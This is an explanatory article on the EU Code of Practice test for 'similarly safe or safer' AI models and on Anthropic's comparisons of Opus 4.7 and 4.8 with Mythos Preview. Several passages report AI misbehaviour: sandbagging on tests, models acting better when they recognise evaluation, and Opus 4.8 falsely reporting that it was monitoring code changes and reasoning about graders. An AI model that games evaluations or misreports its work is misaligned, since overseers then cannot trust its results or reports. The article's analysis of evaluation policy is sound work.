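# Comparative safety analysis against reference models: when a new AI model may be given lighter safety scrutiny

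## What it means to judge a new AI model by an earlier one

In a comparative safety analysis, a developer decides how much scrutiny a new artificial intelligence (AI) model needs by comparing it with a reference model, an earlier model that has already passed an assessment. If the new model adds no danger beyond that of the reference model, the developer can rely on the earlier findings and skip part of the work. AI companies reason this way in their system cards, the documents on tests and safeguards that they publish with new models. In July 2025 the European Union turned this reasoning into a formal test in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products.

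*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), a talk by the founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, gives a simple example. A developer trains a large, a medium and a small model at the same time and plans to release all three. On Campos's reading of the Code, the three models do not need the same scrutiny. If the developer can demonstrate that the large model is safe, and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it will have little left to do for the smaller models, and most of its effort will go into the large one.

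The small model and the large one share a developer and probably much of their data and training method, and the small one can usually do less. If the large model could not help anyone build a weapon, it seems wasteful to spend weeks establishing that the weaker one cannot either. However, a less capable model is not necessarily better behaved, and the small model may reach many more users because it is the cheapest to run. The strength of the argument depends on what the developer compares.

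### The terms of the comparison

The European test concerns systemic risk, a term from the EU's AI Act of 2024. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) repeat the legal definition. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale through the firms and products that depend on the model. For example, a model poses a systemic risk if it enables thousands of people to break into hospital networks, but not if it only gives a customer the wrong opening hours. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant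 part of the Code, lists four systemic risks that every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation of people.

These risks have several sources, and two models can match on one but differ on another. A capability is something a model can do when someone makes it try, such as finding an unknown flaw in software and writing code to exploit it. A propensity is something a model tends to do without anyone asking, such as inventing facts or deceiving its users. An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do. Giving a model a web browser, more computing power or ten million more users changes its affordances without changing the model itself. The form of release also affects affordances, since people can often strip the safeguards from a model they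 can download.

A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting who can use it. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model with strong skills in finding software vulnerabilities, to selected and vetted partners to reduce criminal misuse and give defenders time to adapt.

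A risk scenario describes a specific path by which a model could lead to a given harm, rather than a category of harm such as "cyberattack". For example, a criminal group without trained programmers might buy access to a model, get around its refusals, use it to find a flaw in a water company's control software, and cut off a city's water supply. Campos considered writing down such scenarios one of the larger changes that the Code would bring. Companies other than Meta had almost never published theirs, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's danger thresholds had any basis. Comparing models also requires written scenarios, because a developer can hardly claim that a new model opens no new path to harm if it never described the paths opened by the earlier one.

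### The full assessment

How much work comparison saves a developer depends on what the full assessment requires. Under the Code, a full assessment has four steps. The developer identifies the systemic risks from the model, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds mitigations and returns to the first step. It must complete this process before it places a model on the EU market, and again whenever something materially undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risks. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at set points in the model's development. The results can prompt a full assessment but do not replace one.

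To identify systemic risks, the developer has to look beyond the four compulsory ones, drawing on examples that range from major accidents to damage to democratic processes. It also has to write scenarios for every systemic risk it finds.

Most of the work is in the analysis. The developer gathers evidence that does not depend on the particular model, such as incident records and expert interviews. It then tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". The tests must include strong elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capability. A model that fails a hacking task when given a bare instruction may succeed with better tools, more computing time or additional training, and a determined attacker would supply all of these. Developers must therefore be at least as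 good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could.

This takes qualified people and considerable time. As indicative qualifications for testers, the Code lists a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of designing recognised evaluations, or three years of work in the field. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. The developer must also bring in independent external evaluators, qualified testers who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. It may go without them if the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer, or if an early search found nobody qualified. If the search failed, the developer must treat the missing evidence as added uncertainty. A search could plausibly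 fail, since the European Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that the field of external evaluators was still developing and that their methods might at first be inconsistent. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* records a workshop by its AI Office, which supervises these rules, on the qualifications and independence such evaluators need.

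To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer compares its findings with risk tiers that it has defined in advance, mainly by capability. It adds a safety margin for testing errors, later improvements in the model and mitigations that may fail. Although the developer sets its own tiers, CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, saw some protection in this approach, since a company that must fix its tiers beforehand cannot relax them when a release is due. Martino Lena (2026) was less satisfied. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, she writes that companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Her complaint also applies to comparison, because a developer that clears a new model for its likeness to an old one carries over every such decision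 it made about the old one.

### Lighter scrutiny and lighter mitigations

A developer that argues from comparison with an earlier model may want either of two concessions. One is lighter scrutiny, with fewer tests, no outside evaluators and shorter reports, which reduces what the developer and the regulator know about the new model. The other is lighter mitigations, such as weaker filters, fewer refusals or more open access, which increase what other people can do with it.

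A new model can be less capable than an earlier one and still be more dangerous. Suppose a developer's large model could give real help with a cyberattack, and its risk is acceptable only because filters catch such requests. The developer also has a small model that is slightly less capable. If the small model has the same filters, the developer has a fair argument that it adds no risk and needs less testing. If it has no filters, it may well be the more dangerous of the two, and the large model's good result is no evidence about it. In Campos's example, too, the developer saves effort on the smaller models provided that it applies similar mitigations to them.

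The Code takes the same approach. Roughly, a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and there is no other reason to expect more risk. The developer of such a model need not use independent external evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, send the AI Office an updated report every six months, or publish a summary of its findings. These exemptions all concern scrutiny. The commitment on safety mitigations contains no exemption, so the developer must still put in place whatever safeguards keep the risk acceptable. It may conclude that a weak model needs few safeguards, but it must base that conclusion on the weak model itself, not on its similarity to a well-guarded one.

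Comparison with another model does reduce the protection required in one case. The Code's security commitment, which deals with theft and unauthorised release, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Presumably a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free.

### The legal setting

The underlying duties come from Article 55(1) of the AI Act, which applies to providers (those who develop a model and place it on the market) whose models pose systemic risk. As CSET summarised the duties, providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. Article 56(2)(d) is the legal basis for lighter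 treatment. The Code's drafters cited it for the principle that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks, and added that developers need not duplicate assessments that still fit the model's risks.

The Code is voluntary. Independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show how it does so, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code. GovAI points out in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI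 Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code also informs the Commission's view of such alternatives. The Commission's guidelines reserve a "presumption of conformity" for harmonised technical standards, although CSET wrote that signatories to the Code enjoy one. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and can probably expect fewer requests for information.

For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, evaluate models itself, request corrective measures up to and including a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some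 covered security, external evaluations and post-release monitoring. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. If a company claims that its new model is no more dangerous than its old one, the Commission can now test that claim.

### New models and new versions

A comparison requires two distinct models, and product names do not show whether there are two. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Anything the provider does with the result afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. An upgrade based on an old pre-training run is therefore the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name. Changes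 made by another company are assessed differently. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Under this approach, the models in Campos's example count as three models if each had its own large pre-training run. The count is less clear if the developer made the small one by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of the large one. The Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and it adopted its broad notion of a model because of this difficulty.

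An upgrade can still need scrutiny even if it counts as the same model. If further training, new tools or more computing power materially change a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, the developer may have to update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable. If a deliberate change triggers the update, the developer must finish the full assessment before releasing the changed model. In its rules on comparisons, the Code uses "model" more narrowly to mean a single version, so the developer has to decide which versions of the old and new models it is comparing, including their filters and tools.

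### Three views of when comparison is enough

The Code's drafters thought a developer could scrutinise a model less if it adds no material risk over one that has already passed assessment. Others would compare a new model with whatever people can already use, including competitors' products, and count only its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already there. The AI Office has been wary of that approach. According to the German trade article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it lets companies invoke marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements of evidence and procedure. The most demanding view is that every model needs a full assessment, because quick benchmarks may miss a rise in risk, models with similar scores may cause harm in different ways, and a reference model that was acceptable when its developer assessed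 it may not stay so.

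## The European test for a similarly safe or safer model

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the formal test for comparing models in Appendix 2 of its safety and security chapter. Appendix 2.1 lists what an earlier model needs to count as a safe reference model, and Appendix 2.2 lists what a new model needs to count as similarly safe or safer. The appendix is about a page long, and several duties elsewhere in the chapter depend on it.

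A developer applies both lists to one systemic risk at a time. A new model may be similarly safe with regard to chemical weapons but not cyberattacks, and the text does not prevent the developer from using different reference models for different risks. The developer makes the judgement itself. Appendix 2 contains no approval procedure, so the AI Office learns of the claim from the Model Report and can dispute it afterwards.

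### Which earlier models can serve as a reference

An earlier model meets the first requirement if its developer has completed the full assessment and judged its systemic risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the Model Report. It also meets the requirement if it was on the market before the chapter appeared on 10 July 2025. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models on the EU market at that time. All three meet the requirement by date alone, regardless of what testing their developers did, so a "safe reference model" may be one that nobody has assessed under the Code. The drafters presumably wanted companies to have some reference models from the start, since no model could yet have completed an assessment under the new rules.

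The developer must also have sufficient visibility into the reference model, which means knowing enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations. The Code presumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models. For another company's model, the Code presumes it only if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters, the numerical values that determine how the model behaves. A developer that can only use a competitor's model through a paid interface will rarely meet this standard. One that can download the model comes closer, but it cannot tell from the parameters what data the model was trained on or what earlier tests found.

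Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's systemic risks are unacceptable. For a model from before July 2025, this is the only requirement that concerns its safety. For instance, if criminals have since used such a model to break into hospital networks, its developer could hardly keep treating it as a safe reference for cyber risk. When a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

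The Code does not settle whether a developer that clears one model by comparison can use that model as the reference for the next. The rule on lost references mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that a model cleared by comparison has not completed the full assessment and so does not qualify. A developer could reply that the model completed everything the rules required. The question matters because each model in such a chain could be slightly more capable than the one before.

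### What the developer must show about the new model

A new model meets the scenario condition only if the developer, after identifying the systemic risks, does not reasonably foresee any scenario for the risk in question that differs materially from those of the reference model. Suppose the reference model can write deceptive emails, and the new one can also hold telephone conversations in a cloned voice. Someone could use either model to manipulate government officials, but the calls add a path to harm that the reference model lacks. The new model would probably fail the scenario condition for harmful manipulation.

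The developer must identify the new model's risks and write its scenarios before it can tell whether any scenario is new, so it cannot use comparison to skip risk identification. It must draw on what it knows about similar models, on past incidents and on information from the AI Office, as it would for any other model. If the reference model predates the Code, the developer may have to write scenarios for that model too.

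The new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks must also all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, so a single higher score outside that margin is enough to fail. However, the developer chooses the benchmarks, and it has fewer chances to fail if it runs two than if it runs ten. The benchmarks must be relevant and at least state of the art, which partly limits this choice.

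The light benchmarks used in the comparison must meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation, because Appendix 2.2 places them under Measure 3.2, the general rule on model evaluations. Qualified people must run them, make a serious attempt to elicit the model's full capability, and obtain results that others could reproduce. The automated tests that developers run at set points in training need not meet these standards, so a quick score from one of those tests is not enough for the comparison.

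The benchmark condition also assumes that a lower score means less danger. This is true of a test of hacking skill, but not of one that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Presumably the drafters had capability tests in mind.

The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the systemic risk. For example, a new model may know more facts about toxic chemicals but still be no help with the laboratory steps at which an amateur would fail. This exception covers real improvements, unlike the margin of error, which covers scores too close for the test to distinguish the two models. To use the exception, the developer has to explain why the improvement does not matter in its risk scenarios, which it cannot do from benchmark scores alone.

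The remaining condition covers what benchmarks miss. There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen. A small model can therefore fail this condition even if it scores lower than its reference on every test, for instance because it has weaker filters, reaches far more people or can be downloaded.

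The developer compares single versions, so a favourable result may cover only part of a product. Elsewhere in the chapter, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. A developer could therefore show that the filtered version of its model is similarly safe without showing anything about the unfiltered version.

The developer must add a sufficiently wide safety margin for missing information and measurement errors when it judges its visibility into the reference model, the benchmark scores and the known differences. This limits how much it can benefit from the allowance for error in the benchmark condition. If a test is so imprecise that the new model could be much more capable than its score suggests, the developer should not cite that imprecision to call the two models equal. The drafters gave no figure for the safety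 margin or the allowance for error, and the glossary does not define "negligible", "material" or "light-weight". The safety margin does not apply to the scenario condition, which depends on what the developer can reasonably foresee.

### The duties that lapse

Four provisions elsewhere in the chapter release a developer from a duty if the new model has this status. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer need not bring in independent external evaluators before release for a risk on which the model qualifies. This exemption probably saves the most time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of how long a public call for evaluators might stay open. A developer that waited for the call to close and then spent another 20 on testing would need about eight weeks. The exemption would save less time for a developer that would otherwise have looked for evaluators early and had them test while it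 ran its own tests.

Measure 3.5 normally requires the developer to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release. They receive the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought (the written reasoning a model produces before it answers). The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. The developer need not provide this access for a risk on which the model is similarly safe, so the exemption also removes a way for outsiders to find and publish problems that the developer missed.

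Measure 7.6 requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A model is exempt if it is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified, if it has not changed since the last report, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month. Small models usually fall outside the rule anyway, so the first exemption is more useful for a new flagship model that is no more capable than its predecessor.

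Under Measure 10.2, a developer must publish a summary of its Model Report if this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The wording of this exemption does not distinguish between risks, but Appendix 2 grants that status only for one risk at a time. The most sensible reading is therefore that the model must qualify on every risk. Otherwise a developer could withhold its findings on cyberattacks because the model qualified on chemical risks.

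Measure 10.2 also covers the developer's Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks in general. The developer may leave the framework's summary unpublished only if all of its models are similarly safe or safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* merges the two rules into one exception, which makes the framework exemption look easier to obtain than it is. A developer that uses its own flagship as the reference can hardly meet the stricter condition while the flagship is on the market, because the flagship would need a reference of its own.

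No other exemption in the chapter depends on Appendix 2. The appendix mentions "exemptions and/or reductions", but no provision merely reduces a duty because a model is similarly safe or safer. A developer might cite the phrase to justify less testing, but the principle of proportionality, which mentions "the level of detail in documentation and reporting" in particular, would be a better argument. However, that principle appears in the recitals, the introductory statements that guide interpretation, and a recital does not remove a specific duty.

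Other rules reduce a developer's work on different grounds. A developer may reuse earlier findings about the same model and refer the AI Office to information it has already provided. It may also cover several models in one Model Report if it cannot explain its work on one without referring to the others. Smaller companies can write less detailed reports. The security exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one has its own test, which does not require a safe reference model.

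### The duties that stay

The developer still has to complete the full assessment, except for the external evaluation. Its own staff must test the model, including with open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The commitments on safety and security mitigations still apply. The developer may also need outside security reviewers, because Appendix 2 does not affect the Code's requirement for independent security reviews where the developer's own expertise is inadequate.

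The developer must still write a Model Report before release, and the comparison adds to what it must contain. Under Measure 7.3, the developer must justify how the reference model and the new model meet each condition of Appendix 2. Under Measure 7.4, if no external evaluator took part, it must explain why it was entitled to go without one. The report must also include the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can use this material to examine the developer's claim, but if no external evaluator took part, it has no independent findings to compare with the developer's.

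The AI Office may not have this material until three weeks after the model goes on sale. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not contain the justifications under Measures 7.3 and 7.4, which include the detailed case for the comparison.

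After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model by other means, such as user feedback and reports of misuse. It must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the harm. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must also update the Model Report whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, even if exempt from the six-monthly updates.

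Claiming similarity also has a downside for the developer. The Code's glossary includes safe reference models and similarly safe or safer models among "similar models", and the Code gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of grounds for updating a Model Report. If the reference model is involved in a cyberattack, the developer may therefore have to reconsider the new model as well. The developer would find it hard to dismiss the incident as irrelevant, because it had relied on the similarity between the two models.

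### A hypothetical case

In an invented example, a developer has a large model that has completed the full assessment and now wants to release a smaller one. The small model scores below the large one on chemical and biological tests. On a cyber benchmark, the small model scores 47 and the large one 44, and the developer has established a negligible margin of error of 2 points. The small model also has two new tools: a command line and a program that scans networks for weaknesses.

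The Code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one systemic risk, so the developer also needs evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons. If the small model scores no higher in these areas either and has the same filters, and if the new tools make no difference to any weapons scenario, then the model is similarly safe or safer for this risk.

The small model does not qualify for cyber risk. The gap of 3 points exceeds the margin, so the developer would have to show that the improvement is minor and adds no material risk. Even then, the tools would remain a problem because they let the small model search a network for weak points itself, whereas the large model could only advise a human attacker. This probably creates a materially different scenario, and it is in any case a known difference that could increase the risk. A score of 45 would have met the benchmark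 condition, but the small model would still not qualify because of its tools. The developer must also have obtained the score of 47 with the tools switched on, because the Code requires tests to match the model's expected conditions of use.

| Duty | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release | Lapses | Stays |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Lapses | Stays |
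| Six-monthly updates, if the model is among the developer's most capable | Stays | Stays |
| Published summary of the Model Report, where necessary | Stays, on the most sensible reading | Stays |
| The developer's own tests, mitigations, Model Report and incident reporting | Stays | Stays |

The duties in the third and fourth rows still apply to the whole model because it does not qualify for cyber risk, and they are lifted only if the model qualifies for every risk. The developer would also have to judge loss of control and harmful manipulation separately. A command line could well matter for loss of control, because it allows the model to act on other computers. If the developer removed the tools, it would still have to explain the 3 points.

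### How the clause changed during drafting

The Commission presented the third draft of the Code on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In that draft, comparison between models relied partly on whether one was derived from the other. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, proposed that developers take account of "safe originator models" when they analysed a risk, and that a model be assessed externally before release unless it "can be deemed sufficiently safe".

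METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote a safety framework for an imaginary developer to show how a company might apply that draft. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* covers "safely derived models", which a developer makes by making minor changes to a model it has already assessed. If the reasons for accepting the original model's risk clearly apply to the modified one, the developer may skip "some or all" of the framework's processes. The framework also exempts safely derived models, and models similar to other safe models, from external assessment before release.

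The final text no longer requires a model to be derived from its reference model. A model with its own pre-training run can now qualify, and a modified model does not qualify merely because its original did. The final exemptions are also narrower than METR's "some or all", since they cover only a few specific duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, many models that a developer might once have called safely derived count as new versions of an existing model, so the developer can reuse earlier findings without relying on Appendix 2.

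In March the drafters had also written that the Code should avoid unnecessary proxy metrics and resist circumvention. Light benchmarks are a proxy for risk, and a developer could choose them to its advantage. The conditions on scenarios and known differences partly protect against this, because a model with low enough scores can still fail either one.

### METR's wording and official guidance

The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), rewritten for the final Code, follows the conditions of Appendix 2 closely and makes some of them more concrete. It specifies "capability benchmarks", which avoids the problem of tests on which a higher score means a safer model. It also lists deployment among the differences a developer should check, and names monitoring after release and incident reports as the evidence on whether the reference model is still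 safe.

METR's example framework relaxes more requirements for a similarly safe model than the Code does. Its imaginary developer may conduct "lighter-touch evaluations", reduce external evaluation and post-market monitoring, and simplify its reporting. The Code exempts a similarly safe model from external evaluation and from the duty to give evaluators access, but it doesn't generally permit less testing or monitoring. The framework still commits the developer to fully assess every risk on which the model does not qualify, to keep monitoring for unexpected capabilities, and to make a new decision if new information emerges. METR warned that the example might not fully adhere to the Code, and when it revised the document in November 2025, it added that it did not believe the framework reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the passage on lighter evaluations could do less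 than it agreed to when it signed the Code.

Guidance from the AI Office could settle some of these differences. The chairs asked the Office to continually supplement the Code with advice on how to comply in light of new developments, and the recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with that guidance. The Commission's guidelines already help determine whether two versions are the same model. They do not specify how large a negligible margin can be or when an increase in risk becomes material, so a developer that relies on Appendix 2 has to justify its own choices on both in the Model Report.

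## The case for lighter scrutiny of models that add no risk

The European test lets a developer skip some duties for a new model that adds no material risk to that of a safe reference model. Companies also compare models in this way for their own purposes, and the reasoning has the same structure in both settings. For a single risk, such as help with biological weapons, it runs:

1. The developer assessed the risk of the reference model and found it acceptable.
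2. The new model is no more capable in any area that matters for this risk.
3. Its propensities are no worse.
4. Its mitigations are at least as strong.
5. Its access and uses are no wider.
6. Therefore, the risk of the new model is acceptable too.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion needs a further assumption. Risk must depend only on capability (c), propensities (p), mitigations (m) and access (a). It must never fall when a model becomes more capable, worse behaved or more widely available, and never rise when its mitigations improve. If R stands for risk, it then follows that

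R(c, p, m, a) for the new model ≤ R(c, p, m, a) for the reference model ≤ the risk the developer accepts.

The developer only has to know the direction of each difference and does not have to calculate either risk. This is an advantage because nobody can reliably estimate the probability that a model will help to cause a pandemic, but a developer can easily give two models the same test.

However, each of the four factors has many parts. Capability in biology includes recalling facts, interpreting laboratory images, designing genetic sequences and planning months of work. Strictly, the argument holds only if the new model is no better at any of these. If it is better at one and worse at three, the developer has to weigh the gain against the losses, which means estimating the risk after all. Likewise, a more capable model with stronger filters may well be safer overall, but the developer can't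 show this without knowing how much protection the filters give.

The argument also applies to the risk of a single model, not the combined risk of all the developer's models. This matters little if the new model replaces the reference model. But if the developer offers both, more people may use one or the other, and two risks that are acceptable separately may add up to a total that the developer would have rejected.

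### What a developer can measure

Capability is the easiest factor to compare. The developer can give both models the same tasks and tools, although it still has to judge whether the tasks cover the skills relevant to the harm. It can partly measure how strong the mitigations are, for instance by attacking the filters on both models and counting how often they fail. On access, the developer knows whether it has opened a model to the public, but it can't know in advance what a new group of users will try.

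Propensities are harder to compare than capabilities. A developer can count how often each model lies or breaks rules in simulated situations, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A few thousand simulations may also miss a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations.

The premise about the reference model depends most on judgement, because the comparison relies on every decision the developer made when it assessed that model. A developer that underestimated the reference model's risks could compare the two models perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

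### Why less testing can be reasonable

The Code's principle of proportionality supports lighter treatment only for a model whose risk is known to be low, so a developer can't cite it instead of showing that the risk is low. The related rule against duplicating assessments that still hold is a stronger argument for lighter scrutiny. If experts spent weeks with a strong model and found that it could not plan a new biological weapon, they would probably reach the same result with a weaker one.

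In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help, for models that do not extend its capability frontier, meaning the best that any of its models can do. It reasons that the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. On this reasoning, a test is worth its cost only if it has a fair chance of changing a decision. But the developer estimates this chance itself and saves money when its estimate is low.

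Testing weaker models less also leaves more time for the strongest one. Qualified evaluators can be hard to find, and a virologist who spends a month on a weaker model cannot spend that month on the strongest. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in the spring of 2026, much more attention than the models that followed it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely. It also organised two uplift trials in biology and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to obtain dangerous help from a model.

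A developer that concentrates its effort this way may neglect its routine tests and lose the means to make later comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example. Anthropic already applied safeguards against help with known chemical and biological weapons by default, so it developed better tests for new weapons and did not upgrade its tests for known ones. One of the older tests then gave a confusing result when Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed this was because the test's grading script had marked Mythos Preview unfairly.

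### Anthropic's trigger for a new analysis

Anthropic makes these comparisons under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It publishes a system card with each major model and, less often, a Risk Report covering all its models. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a model affects the latest Risk Report.

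This trigger corresponds only to the argument's premise about capability. A weaker model does not set it off even if the company removes the model's filters or releases it to many more people, although Anthropic may publish an analysis voluntarily. The policy is also separate from the European test. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 card that it complies with the Code of Practice through another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The comparisons that follow are the company's judgements under its own policy.

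### Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 against Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview did meet the trigger, because it was significantly more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the previous Risk Report. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that catastrophic risks remained low. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, as very low but higher than for earlier models.

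Nine days later the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and conceded that it trailed Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned that if Mythos did not cross the policy's danger thresholds, one could assume that Opus 4.7 did not either.

However, Opus 4.7 behaved worse than Mythos Preview, the more capable model. In its release post, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still had the lowest rate of misaligned behaviour in its automated audit, and that Opus 4.7 was a modest improvement on Opus 4.6. Compared with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 therefore met the premise about capability but not the one about propensities. Anthropic kept the rating at "very low". This may have been right, since a less capable model is less able to do harm unnoticed, but it required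 the company to weigh worse behaviour against lower capability.

For Opus 4.8, which followed on 28 May, Anthropic limited its chemical and biological evaluations to automated tests. It held no expert red-teaming sessions or uplift trials, on the grounds that Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview. Most of the scores supported this. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 0.77 and 0.89 from start to finish, against 0.81 and 0.94 for Mythos Preview. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.47 against 0.574.

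The evidence on chemical weapons was less direct. Experts had tested Mythos Preview and found it good at summarising the literature but prone to errors that would lead to failure. Anthropic took these findings as an upper limit for Opus 4.8 because it did no better overall than Mythos Preview on the biological tests or on a test of organic chemistry, the only chemistry test in the comparison.

Opus 4.8 beat the reference model, Mythos Preview, on two tests, and Anthropic had to explain why. One tested whether a model could design DNA fragments that would get past the safety screening of companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten viruses and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to the faulty grading script. If so, the result is not evidence either way about whether Opus 4.8 is more capable.

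In the other test, each model predicted how well a set of RNA sequences would perform. The score was a correlation between the predicted and true rankings, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Opus 4.8 scored 0.786 and Mythos Preview 0.768. Anthropic pointed out that a laboratory would make only the most promising sequences, and added a score for the top 5% alone. On that score, the models were in the expected order, with Mythos Preview at 0.214 and Opus 4.8 at -0.029. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic apparently added the score after seeing the original result, which makes it less convincing than one chosen beforehand.

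Anthropic relied almost entirely on comparison when it assessed Opus 4.8 for automated AI research. It had concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its research staff and had not dramatically accelerated AI progress, and it wrote that "both conclusions carry over directly" to Opus 4.8. It did not repeat its staff survey, and it calculated the model's score on its general capability index from 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25. Opus 4.8 scored 155.5, between Opus 4.7 at 154.1 and Mythos Preview at 158.3. Anthropic still looked for the new model's own failures in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions. In one session, Opus 4.8 repeatedly reported that it was monitoring a set of code changes when nothing was monitoring them.

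Anthropic saved much less work on misalignment. It ran a long alignment assessment of Opus 4.8, reviewed its behaviour in training and internal use, and received outside results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. A developer can't infer good behaviour from low capability, so it has to test each model's behaviour. The tests were harder to interpret than before, because Opus 4.8 more often reasoned about graders in training and remarked during tests that it might be under evaluation. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had significantly undermined its conclusions.

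### A restricted reference model and a general release

Only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, and their terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 went on general release, so the comparison with Mythos Preview does not satisfy the premise about access. Opus 4.7 is the obvious alternative reference for Opus 4.8, since the public already had it, but Opus 4.8 is more capable.

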